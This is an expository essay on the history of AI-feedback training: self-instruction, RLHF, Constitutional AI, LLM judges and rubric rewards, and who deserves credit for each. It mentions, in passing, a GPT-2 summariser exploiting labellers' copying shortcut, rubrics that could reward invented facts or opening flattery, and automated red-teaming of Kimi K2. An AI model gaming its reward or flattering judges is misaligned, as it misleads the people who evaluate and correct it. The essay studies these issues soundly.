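Alpaca made the method famous. Training it cost under $100, not counting the data. Five students who helped develop it compared its answers blind with text-davinci-003's, and Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. So few comparisons, judged only by the model's own developers, can't show that the two were equally good. Alpaca also often made things up, such as the wrong capital for Tanzania. But the result showed that a university group could get close to a commercial model's style for a few hundred dollars. Companies couldn't simply copy it, because Meta licensed LLaMA only for non-commercial use and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competitors.

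### What "aligning" means in Self-Instruct's title

The revised version of Self-Instruct gives little evidence that the project came out of alignment research, despite its full title, *Aligning Language Models with Self-Generated Instructions*. Wang and colleagues cite InstructGPT as a project with a similar goal, use its models for comparison, and complain that OpenAI's private data makes it hard to study. They don't cite Constitutional AI, OpenAI's critic models, or any of the 2018 oversight proposals.

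Constitutional AI was too new for the first version of Self-Instruct to draw on, but the revised version cites work from as late as May 2023. One of the papers it cites, which adopted the Self-Instruct idea, has "Principle-driven self-alignment" in its title. Wang and colleagues therefore knew of related work on written principles by then, but they still didn't present Anthropic's method as a source for their own or as closely related to it.

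Wang and colleagues use "align" to mean getting a model to follow instructions better. A researcher worried about superhuman AI might use the same word for making sure that a system doesn't deceive its supervisors. Wang and colleagues may have picked up the word from InstructGPT, which OpenAI's Alignment team built, but that wouldn't mean they took their method from it too. They worry that Self-Instruct might amplify stereotypes, work badly for unusual requests, and favour groups that can afford large models, which are different concerns from those of oversight researchers.

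The paper owes something to alignment research, since InstructGPT helped set the goal and supplied the model that rewrote the answers. But nothing in the references suggests that the procedure for generating data came from research on oversight.

### Imitating GPT-4 or learning from its preferences

By 2023, people training open chatbots often combined methods descended from self-instruction with RLAIF. They fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it further on GPT-4's preferences between answers. The second step usually improved the model a lot, which looked like a success for AI feedback.

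In 2024, Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, pointed out that the two steps used different teachers. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5, so its preferences might only be making up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers. To find out, they took about 46,000 prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and trained several base models in three ways:

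- **Weak imitation:** the model imitates GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- **Weak imitation with AI feedback:** the model imitates GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learns from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%.
- **Strong imitation:** the model imitates GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

For the feedback step, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate preference model. It uses the same loss as a preference model, but replaces the score $r(x,y)$ with

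$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this step, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is positive if the model has become more likely to give answer $y$. Training therefore makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

AI feedback generally raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points compared with weak imitation. But strong imitation matched or beat AI feedback for every base model. Training a model on GPT-4's preferences after it had imitated GPT-4 gave little or no further improvement. Sharma and colleagues found much the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. Imitation may also take less computing power, because a model has to read two answers to compare them but only has to write one for imitation.

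They explain this with a toy problem with 100 possible answers. The teacher's typical answer is better than about 80% of them, and the student's is better than about 40%. In this model, feedback changes the student's probabilities to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\propto\pi_{\text{student}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $r(a)$ is the learned reward for answer $a$. Suppose the student gives an excellent answer once in a million tries, and the reward for it is 1 point higher than for its usual answer. With $\beta=0.1$, feedback multiplies the excellent answer's relative odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, but it is still only about 2% as likely as the usual one. The learned reward is also unreliable for answers that rarely appeared in the comparisons. Imitation avoids both problems by showing the student good answers directly.

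A weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4 or Claude also judged the results. Sharma and colleagues thought this should favour AI feedback, since the same model, with the same prompt, had supplied the training preferences. But it could equally favour imitation. Research cited by Lambert found that models tend to prefer their own writing, and the imitators had learned to write like the judge. Human ratings would have helped to settle this.

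Imitation also did better in a smaller test of the reinforcement learning algorithm normally used in RLHF. With that algorithm, AI feedback added at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 with DPO, though Sharma and colleagues suspect that their limited computing budget partly explains the smaller gain.

### Which research produced the gains

The two steps have different origins, which affects who deserves credit. Training on AI preferences goes back to Constitutional AI, which has ties to oversight research, while imitating a stronger model's answers goes back to distillation and, for chatbots, to Self-Instruct and Alpaca. If Sharma and colleagues are right, many open chatbots would have been about as good without RLAIF, as long as their developers had collected answers from GPT-4. Oversight research then deserves less counterfactual credit for those chatbots than it would seem from their training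 recipes, and distillation and OpenAI, which built GPT-4, deserve more.

The finding doesn't carry over to Constitutional AI, because Anthropic had no stronger assistant to imitate and wanted a more harmless model, not just one that followed instructions better. Google's researchers also improved a summariser using labels from a model of the same size, so a gap between teacher and student can't explain the improvement. Sharma and colleagues say that AI feedback could still be a cheap way to instil safe behaviour. They also warn against applying their result to human feedback, since people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

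The paper also shows how citations can mislead when used to assign credit. It cites "Bai et al. 2022" as a source of AI feedback, but the matching entry in its reference list is Anthropic's earlier paper on human feedback, so a count of citations to Constitutional AI would miss it.

Later practice has partly supported them. In a July 2026 copy of his lecture, Lambert says that model-written answers have "largely won" for fine-tuning. The datasets have grown from about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in Alpaca to about 10 billion in a 2025 collection of reasoning examples. He finds the evidence on preference labels more mixed. Early studies claimed that AI labels could fully replace human ones, but later work got the best results by sending hard cases to people and most of the rest to models.

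Lambert also describes a fast-growing method, on-policy distillation, that combines imitation with feedback. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token in it:

$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}-\log\pi_{\text{student}}$$

If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gave it 0.1, the score is about 1.6, and training makes the student more likely to choose that token again. This is AI feedback, since the teacher scores the student's output and the student learns from those scores. But Lambert traces the method to Hinton's distillation and to a 2011 method for learning from an expert's corrections, not to Constitutional AI.

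## How the separate lines of work came to rely on each other

The papers on LLM judging and self-instruction show little direct influence from oversight research. But many of the researchers used GPT-4 or InstructGPT models, which OpenAI's alignment researchers had helped train. A team could therefore depend on alignment research without having read any of it.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) also noted, in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, that the chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna still relied on the human feedback OpenAI had collected for its own models, because Alpaca learned from an InstructGPT model's answers and Vicuna from ChatGPT's. How much credit alignment research deserves for this depends on how much of RLHF came from alignment researchers, and on whether the models used as judges and data generators needed RLHF.

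### Where RLHF came from

Researchers had trained agents on human judgements for years before alignment researchers took up the idea. From about 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed TAMER, a system that learned a reward function from a person's feedback. In 2012, Akrour and others trained an agent on people's preferences between its complete attempts at a task. Their tasks were small enough that they could assume the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features.

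In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced those hand-chosen features with neural networks. They say they follow the "same basic approach" as Akrour's group and collect comparisons much as Wilson and others did in a 2012 paper. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) also describes their work as an extension of earlier methods.

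In their version, a person watches two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model learns to predict these choices as InstructGPT's preference model does, except that it adds up the rewards over each clip instead of scoring a whole answer once. If the clips total 3 and 2 points, for example, it gives the first about a 73% probability of being picked. Both models use a formula from a 1952 statistics paper by Bradley and Terry.

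Using short clips saved a lot of labour. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, but used less than ten times as much human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, and it is hard to write a reward for that task by hand.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. If its reward is a simple one based on its sensors, the robot might score well without doing what its owner wants. They connect this problem to the worry that AI systems will pursue goals that differ from ours, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

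Two years later at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They thought that learning rewards for language was "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". They also argued that an agent needs language to help people supervise it, and cited the 2018 proposals for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. This is good evidence that oversight research motivated the move from robots to text.

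They kept GPT-2 from drifting into nonsense by subtracting a penalty from its reward:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the answer loses about 0.3 points. Ziegler and colleagues took this idea from work by Natasha Jaques and others on generating music and dialogue.

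With 5,000 comparisons, GPT-2 learned to continue stories in a more cheerful or descriptive style. It did less well at summarizing articles, where after 60,000 comparisons it mostly copied whole sentences, and labellers liked the result. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers judged accuracy by checking for copying, so the model may have learned to exploit that shortcut.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by training labellers more carefully and answering their questions in a shared chat room. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. The team, led by Christiano, gave long-term concerns about misalignment as part of its motivation and chose summarisation as a way to make progress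 in the short term. It credited its reward modelling to earlier work on ranking, which other researchers had used to order search results by what people clicked on.

InstructGPT followed in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as a way to test alignment techniques on a product with real customers, and they call RLHF an important building block in the same three 2018 proposals. They also wanted a technique that companies would adopt, and training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

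Alignment researchers were not the first to learn rewards from human comparisons, but they have a strong claim to credit for the version used in chatbots. Christiano co-wrote all four papers from 2017 to 2022, and each later paper cites earlier ones in the series as sources of its method. Other groups were developing similar methods. In 2019, Böhm and others independently trained a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings, and researchers in translation and dialogue had already used human feedback as a reward.

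### Whether LLM judges needed RLHF

Zheng and colleagues attribute GPT-4's suitability as a judge partly to its training. They write that models like it have often been trained with RLHF, so they "already exhibit strong human alignment". This is plausible, since RLHF rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and the model might learn something about those preferences. A proper test would compare GPT-4's verdicts before and after RLHF.

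Zheng and colleagues' experiments show that RLHF wasn't enough to make a good judge. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic assistant, as judges. According to Sun and colleagues' summary of how companies trained their assistants, all three had been trained with RLHF. In one test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked the judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. In another, they took 23 answers containing a list and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

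| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Fooled by the padded list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |

All three judges had been through RLHF, so GPT-4's advantage must come from something else, such as better pretraining or differences in how the companies applied RLHF.

AI feedback didn't strictly require RLHF, since Anthropic's plain pretrained feedback model gave labels good enough to train a less harmful assistant. But when Bai and colleagues wanted the feedback model to write out its reasoning before giving a label, they switched to a model trained by RLHF to be helpful, because it usually reasoned better. RLHF may have helped chatbot evaluation in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues could give GPT-4 a page of instructions with no examples and get back an explanation and a verdict in the right format. Using a plain pretrained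 model as the judge would have taken more work, and the practice might have spread more slowly.

### Whether data generators needed RLHF

The argument for an indirect debt is weaker for model-written training data, because researchers used several OpenAI models that had been through different training.

| Model | How OpenAI trained it | What researchers used it for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | To predict text | Writing the Self-Instruct data |
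| text-davinci-001 | To imitate human-written answers | A comparison for Self-Instruct |
| text-davinci-002 | To follow instructions | Writing the Unnatural Instructions data |
| text-davinci-003 | To imitate answers, then by RLHF | Writing the Alpaca data and rewriting Self-Instruct's answers |

Self-Instruct is the main counterexample, because Wang and colleagues generated their original data with plain GPT-3, a difference they stress when comparing their work with Unnatural Instructions. They also chose text-davinci-001 as their main comparison because OpenAI hadn't used reinforcement learning on it. A team with no access to any model from an alignment project could therefore have developed self-instruction.

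Honovich and colleagues depended on text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, but they describe it only as "instruction-tuned", a term that also covers training on human-written answers alone. Their experiments suggest that this dependence was fairly weak, because plain GPT-3 could generate tasks nearly as well. Its main problem was failing to stop at the end of an answer, which they think simple post-processing might fix.

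Alpaca's reliance on RLHF is the clearest. Its developers took their data from text-davinci-003, which Sun and colleagues list as trained by both imitation and RLHF. But much of what Alpaca learned may have come from the imitation stage, which any company could have carried out by paying people to write answers. Ouyang and colleagues note that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to improve their products.

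Researchers outside alignment teams had also found a way to train models to follow instructions. FLAN and T0, both published in 2021, added written instructions to existing language-processing datasets. For instance, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative could become thousands of requests to say whether a review is positive. Models trained on many such tasks got better at tasks they hadn't been trained on.

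How well this substitutes for InstructGPT depends on the test. On Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3 trained on T0's data scored 37.9, close to the 40.8 of text-davinci-001. On instructions written to resemble users' requests, the T0-trained model did much worse. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar gap on the requests of OpenAI's customers. They compared several versions of GPT-3 with one trained only on contractors' answers:

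- The version trained on T0's data won 27% of comparisons.
- The version trained on FLAN's data won 30%.
- InstructGPT, which had also been through RLHF, won 73%.

In the test, contractors' answers to realistic requests were more useful as training data than relabelled academic datasets, and RLHF improved the model further. The test somewhat favoured InstructGPT, because the requests came from users of an earlier version of it. That version had learned only from contractors' answers, so OpenAI was offering customers an instruction-following model before it added reinforcement learning.

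Besides RLHF, the alignment team contributed to model-written data by collecting realistic requests, hiring people to answer them, and giving outside researchers a model that followed instructions. This work helped the data-generation projects a great deal, but it was closer to ordinary product development than to research on supervising superhuman AI.

### What Constitutional AI owed to capability research

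Alignment researchers also relied on capability research, which aims to make models better at tasks in general. Besides chain-of-thought reasoning, Constitutional AI depended on few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved examples and then continues the pattern. The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 made this technique widely known.

Bai and colleagues used few-shot prompting throughout. The assistant sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a revision, so they put examples of both in the prompt. They also used few-shot prompting to get labels from the feedback model and to generate most of the harmful prompts. Without it, they would have had to train a separate model for some of these jobs or pay people to do them.

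Small models were much worse at recognising harmful answers, so Constitutional AI also depended on several years of work on larger pretrained models. The RLHF papers relied on earlier work too, since OpenAI trained both its summariser and InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017.

These contributions are hard to divide between two communities because some people belonged to both. Jared Kaplan, whom *Constitutional AI* credits with its main ideas, also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, as did his *Constitutional AI* co-authors Amanda Askell, Tom Brown and Ben Mann. Brown had also worked on the 2017 and 2019 papers on human preferences. People who had helped develop few-shot prompting brought it to Anthropic, so calling it an outside influence would be misleading. Chain-of-thought prompting is a better example of a technique Anthropic's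 researchers took from elsewhere.

### Projects that combined the methods

By mid-2023, researchers were deliberately combining self-instruction, written principles and AI judges. Wang and colleagues had already suggested that a reward model like InstructGPT's could pick out the better generated examples.

In May 2023, Sun and colleagues joined self-instruction to written principles in a method called Self-Align. They wanted to train an assistant without copying one that already existed, so they started from LLaMA-65B, a plain text predictor:

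1. The model generates requests by self-instruction, starting from the same 175 tasks that Wang and colleagues had used. Sun and colleagues added 20 types of question that a chatbot is likely to get wrong, such as those about current events.
2. The model reads 16 principles and five worked examples. For each request, it writes down which principles apply, then answers.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the answers alone, so that it no longer needs to read the principles.
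4. They prompt the new model to write longer answers and train on those, because its first answers were often too short.

In one worked example, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. The model writes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge apply. It then tells the user that it can't predict who will be president in 2025, names the president in 2021, and suggests checking a current source.

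Sun and colleagues name their sources for each part of their method. They credit Wang and colleagues for the method of generating requests, and say that their principles drew on Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and research on step-by-step reasoning. The last step uses context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it were still reading a prompt. Anthropic had used that technique on an earlier assistant.

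Constitutional AI picks a principle at random and applies it to an answer the model has already written, whereas Self-Align has the model choose the relevant principles before it answers. Constitutional AI also needs a helpful model to start from, which Anthropic had trained by RLHF. Self-Align doesn't need one, but all its principles have to fit into the prompt at once, and the principles and examples took up more than 1,700 tokens.

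Self-Align needed fewer than 300 lines of human-written text, and the resulting assistant, Dromedary, beat text-davinci-003 and Alpaca on some benchmarks in the researchers' own tests. It therefore shows that a chatbot could be built without the indirect reliance on RLHF that Alpaca and Vicuna had. Self-Align still drew directly on alignment research, because Sun and colleagues adapted part of Anthropic's paper.

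Later projects added AI judges. In October 2023, Ganqu Cui and colleagues released UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored several models' answers to about 64,000 prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The same month, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used UltraFeedback to train a chatbot called Zephyr. They first trained a small model to imitate conversations generated by ChatGPT, then used direct preference optimisation to train it on GPT-4's preferences. Zephyr thus combined distillation with AI feedback, and it relied on two OpenAI models that had been through RLHF.

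*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University published in January 2024, used one model as both assistant and judge. A separate, fixed model, Meta's Llama 2-Chat, generated new prompts by self-instruction. After initial training on human-written examples, the model being trained wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them using a judging prompt. The researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones, then repeated the process with the improved model.

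## What companies' published training methods use and whom they credit

Most of the projects described so far were experiments. Companies' technical reports are better evidence of which methods reached products, because they describe how companies trained the models they deployed. The reports' reference lists also show whose work the companies credited.

The fullest reports come from companies that let anyone download their models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, explains its training methods in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its competitor Moonshot AI does the same in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025).

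In the table, "acknowledged" means the developers say they used, extended or took inspiration from the work. "Matches without citation" means the method closely resembles an earlier one, but the developers cite nobody where they describe it. "No trace" means they cite nobody and the method is too common to link to one source. Some models have several rows because their developers credit different sources for different jobs.

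| System and date of report | What models do in training | Work credited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, December 2022 | Write critiques, revisions and harmful prompts; compare answers | RLHF | Acknowledged |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Classify answers for part of the reward | Sparrow, as "related" | Link acknowledged, but not borrowing |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Vote on answers to open-ended questions | Constitutional AI | Acknowledged |
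| DeepSeek-V3 | Write example answers | None | No trace |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Invent tools and tasks, attempt the tasks, filter the attempts | Self-Instruct, ACEBench and others | Acknowledged |
| Kimi K2 | Check whether claims have support | FACTS Grounding, a benchmark | Acknowledged |
| Kimi K2 | Compare K2's answers using written criteria | None | Matches Constitutional AI without citation |
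| Kimi K2 | Provoke unsafe answers and judge them | None | Matches DeepMind's 2022 work without citation |
| DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | Score V4's attempts using written criteria | None | Matches several methods without citation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Teach the final model by scoring its words | Two works on distillation | Acknowledged |

### DeepSeek-V3 and its own votes

DeepSeek trained V3 with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every answer. It used fixed rules to set the reward where it could. V3 had to put the answer to a maths problem in a set format, such as a box, so that a program could check it. A compiler ran V3's code for programming problems on test cases. DeepSeek preferred rules because a model can't easily exploit them.

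DeepSeek used a reward model to score V3's creative writing from the question and the answer alone, because creative writing has no right answer to check. It trained the reward model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each score, to make it harder for V3 to get a high reward without writing a good answer.

For these broader tasks, DeepSeek says it also used "the constitutional AI approach", with V3's own votes as feedback. It cites Bai and colleagues and, unlike Sharma and colleagues, lists the right paper. This is about as clear as an acknowledgement gets, since it appears in the company's account of how it trained its product.

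DeepSeek tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench, a benchmark for models that evaluate answers. V3 averaged 87.0%, slightly above the best version of GPT-4o (86.7%) and below the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (88.7%). When DeepSeek asked V3 for six verdicts and took the majority, its average rose to 89.6%. The largest gain was on reasoning questions, where its score rose from 84.3% to 89.2%.

Voting helped less than it would have if V3's mistakes had been independent from one vote to the next. If each vote had an independent 87% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right about 98% of the time, so V3 evidently tended to repeat its mistakes. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Repeated votes can average out noise but not bias.

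DeepSeek changed Anthropic's method a good deal. Anthropic had used a plain pretrained model's probabilities to judge harmlessness. DeepSeek used V3's own votes, and applied them to open-ended tasks in general. It says that adding "constitutional inputs" can steer V3 toward what they describe, but in that passage it doesn't list principles or explain how the votes become a reward. DeepSeek may be using "constitutional AI" mostly to mean RLAIF.

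DeepSeek reports that the method significantly improved V3's results in subjective evaluations, but it gives no comparison with a version trained without the votes. V3 scored well on two chatbot tests, Arena-Hard (85.5) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (70.0), but a GPT-4 model graded both. A chatbot trained on one language model's judgments may have an advantage when another grades it.

DeepSeek cites the people who built the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard tests. Yann Dubois, the first author of AlpacaFarm, led the cited AlpacaEval paper, and Wei-Lin Chiang, a co-author of MT-Bench, helped build Arena-Hard. DeepSeek credits Anthropic when a model judges answers for training, but chatbot researchers when a model judges them for evaluation. This is good evidence that developers still saw the two lines of work as separate, even though the task is nearly the same.

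Models also wrote much of V3's fine-tuning data. An internal version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, solved problems accurately but at too much length. DeepSeek therefore trained specialist models to check their work as R1 did but write more concisely, and selected good answers from them. For creative writing and simple questions, an older DeepSeek model wrote the answers and people checked them.

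In a test on the older model, training on data from the specialists raised its score on a set of maths problems from 74.6% to 83.2%, but also made its answers almost twice as long. DeepSeek calls this training method distillation and doesn't cite anyone for the idea.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Many tasks fall between a maths problem with one right answer and a poem that people judge by taste. A travel plan, for example, has no single correct version, but anyone can check whether it stays within the budget. Lambert says developers took up rubrics for such tasks in late 2024 and 2025 to extend reinforcement learning beyond questions with checkable answers.

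In an example he reproduces, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries, each from a different culture and period. The rubric has ten criteria. Five are hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts, and five are broader principles, such as using engaging language. Training on a prompt like this takes five steps:

1. A model or a person writes the rubric. One prompt that Lambert reproduces, for science questions, gives a model the question and an ideal answer, and asks for 7 to 20 criteria. Useful content gets a weight from 1 to 5, and common mistakes get −1 or −2.
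2. The model in training writes several answers.
3. An LLM judge scores each answer on each criterion. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, the judge gives a whole number from 0 to 4, which the researchers convert to a score $s$ between 0 and 1.
4. The researchers average the scores, giving each criterion its weight $w$:

$$R=\frac{\sum w\,s}{\sum w}$$

5. The training algorithm makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

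Suppose an answer names five artefacts, but two come from the same Egyptian dynasty. With four of the criteria and some invented weights and scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score (0–4) | Converted score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five artefacts | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Different cultures and periods | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Explains what is mysterious | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
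| No irrelevant detail | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Total | 15 | | | 12 |

The reward is 12/15, or 0.8. DeepSeek's algorithm, which *DEEPRUBRIC* also uses, then compares it with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The best answer gets an advantage of about 1.4, so training makes it more likely. The worst gets about −1.4 and becomes less likely, and the other two get zero.

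Developers vary the details. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the rubric counts for half of the reward, and the rest depends on the report's format, citations and use of search. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler version as a baseline, in which the judge answers yes or no for each criterion. The answer with two artefacts from one dynasty would probably get a no for the second criterion. If it got a yes for the others, it would score 10/15, or 0.67. The researchers also tested a version that replaces the written verdict with an estimated probability that the answer meets the criterion. This preserves the judge's uncertainty, as Anthropic's soft labels did.

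A rubric rewards only what its writer thought to include. In the museum example, only one of the ten criteria mentions accuracy, and it also covers clarity and organisation. No criterion requires the artefacts to be real, so an answer that includes a convincing invented artefact might lose very few points.

*Reward Engine* (2026) describes one way to find such gaps. Its developers test a reward against counterexamples before training and repair it where it fails. They then check the repaired reward against all the earlier cases and leave it unchanged while it is in use.

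Published accounts trace rubric rewards mainly to chatbot evaluation. In its related-work section, *Reward Engine* first cites Zheng and colleagues on LLM judges, then a 2024 paper by Kim and others on judges that use detailed rubrics, and then two later papers that turned rubrics and checklists into rewards. Lambert likewise writes that rubric rewards grew out of the tools developers had built for LLM judging.

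Alignment researchers had used written criteria as rewards before any of these papers. In 2022, DeepMind trained Sparrow partly with rewards for following written rules, and OpenAI used rubrics to reward GPT-4 in March 2023, three months before Zheng and colleagues named "LLM-as-a-judge". OpenAI's 2024 paper on rule-based rewards splits a rubric into small yes-or-no statements and is especially close to the simpler version of rubric rewards.

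Sparrow, GPT-4 and the rule-based rewards paper therefore give alignment researchers a good claim to having used this method first. They are weaker evidence that later versions came from that work, because a teacher's marking scheme works in much the same way and anyone could have thought of giving one to a model.

### Kimi K2 and its uncredited critic

Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 is a useful contrast to DeepSeek-V3's, because Moonshot also had its model judge its own answers but credited nobody for the idea. It was more generous about its training data. Moonshot wanted K2 to use software tools, such as a calendar or a trading platform, but practising on real ones is slow and expensive. It simulated them instead:

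1. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 descriptions of real tools from GitHub, a website for sharing code, and had models invent over 20,000 more.
2. Models created thousands of agents with different tools and instructions, and wrote tasks for them. Each task came with a rubric that defined success.
3. Each agent attempted its tasks in conversation with simulated users, while another model imitated the tools' responses, including some failures.
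4. An LLM judge compared each attempt with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for fine-tuning.

Moonshot says it was "building on" Self-Instruct and three other works on generating data, and took inspiration from ACEBench, a test of how well models use tools. Moonshot also compares the filtering step to rejection sampling, citing Google's paper on models that improve themselves.

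Another judge checked K2's answers sentence by sentence for factual claims that the context didn't support, and the results also served as a reward in training. Moonshot says this method was inspired by FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests finished models for the same problem.

Moonshot used a different reward for tasks with no checkable answer. Kimi's launch page gives writing a research report as an example. K2 wrote several answers to a prompt, and according to the blog post *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a second copy of K2 compared them in pairs. Moonshot calls this a "Self-Critique Rubric Reward", and it used three kinds of rubric:

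- Core rubrics express what Moonshot calls the assistant's "fundamental values". A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean lists them as clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity.
- Prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop K2 from exploiting the judge. One forbids opening with praise, presumably because a model could learn that flattery scores well.
- Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

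Moonshot's method closely resembles the second stage of Constitutional AI. In both, the developers write down the values they want, a model uses those values to compare answers, and the developers train an assistant on the comparisons. Moonshot also lists safety among the qualities it wanted to improve. But it cites no source for the method, and its reference list has no entry for Constitutional AI, debate or recursive reward modelling.

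Moonshot cited Self-Instruct, which appeared in the same month as Constitutional AI, so age doesn't explain why it left Constitutional AI out. Different employees may have written the two passages, or Moonshot may have thought that AI feedback no longer needed a source. It may also have reached the method independently, since a company with a capable model and no way to check an essay would naturally think of asking the model which essay was better.

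The word "critique" doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Moonshot calls the model that answers the "actor" and the model that judges the "critic". Both are old terms in reinforcement learning, so Moonshot need not have taken them from OpenAI's work on critiques.

Moonshot went beyond Constitutional AI in how it trained the critic. It first used preference data, some from its own staff and some from public datasets, to teach K2 to judge responses. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic using results from tasks with checkable answers. The idea was that learning from maths and code would also make the critic a better judge of essays.

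Oversight researchers had a similar hope when they proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. But Moonshot doesn't report how much the critic's judgement of essays improved, or compare K2 with a version trained without the self-critique reward. K2 ranked fifth on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in July 2025, and first among open models, but those rankings reflect all of its training.

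In Moonshot's safety training, one model wrote prompts meant to provoke K2, and another used a rubric to judge whether the prompts had succeeded. Moonshot cites no source for this method, which resembles the one in a 2022 DeepMind paper by Perez and others that OpenAI credited in its GPT-4 report.

### DeepSeek's citation disappears

By 2026, DeepSeek had moved closer to Moonshot's approach. In earlier systems, a preference model typically gave each answer a single number with no explanation. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* replaced that kind of model with a "generative reward model", which reasons about an answer before scoring it by a rubric. The model being trained also does the scoring, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve both its answers and its scoring. The company says this produced "highly robust scoring" and needed only a small set of human annotations,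 but it gives no figures for either claim.

DeepSeek cites no source for this method in its V4 report. The reference list omits Constitutional AI, which DeepSeek had credited in its V3 report. It also omits InstructGPT and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, even though DeepSeek names RLHF as the traditional approach. The list does include Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, so DeepSeek knew of a very similar method by the time it published, but it doesn't credit Moonshot for the idea either.

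DeepSeek may have developed V4's judge from V3's votes, and so indirectly from Constitutional AI, but the changes were large enough that it may have considered the judge a new method. The V4 report shows no connection to Anthropic, although DeepSeek had acknowledged one 18 months earlier. This is a good reason not to treat Moonshot's silence as evidence that Constitutional AI had no influence on K2, since developers tend to stop citing a method once everyone in the field knows it.

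DeepSeek does cite sources for the last stage of V4's training. It first trained specialist models in subjects such as maths and coding, then combined their skills in one model by on-policy distillation, in which the specialists scored the words that the final model wrote. Distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for its previous model. DeepSeek credits the method to a 2024 paper by Gu and others on distilling language models and a 2025 blog post from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. It thus credits distillation research for a large part of the AI feedback in V4.

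DeepSeek still relied on people for some of its final evaluations. Human raters compared V4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, without knowing which model had written which answer. V4 won or tied 63% of the time. DeepSeek says automated metrics often miss what makes an open-ended answer good. The same concern applies to V4's training, where the model had to judge its own work on tasks that are hard to check.

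### Other developers of open models

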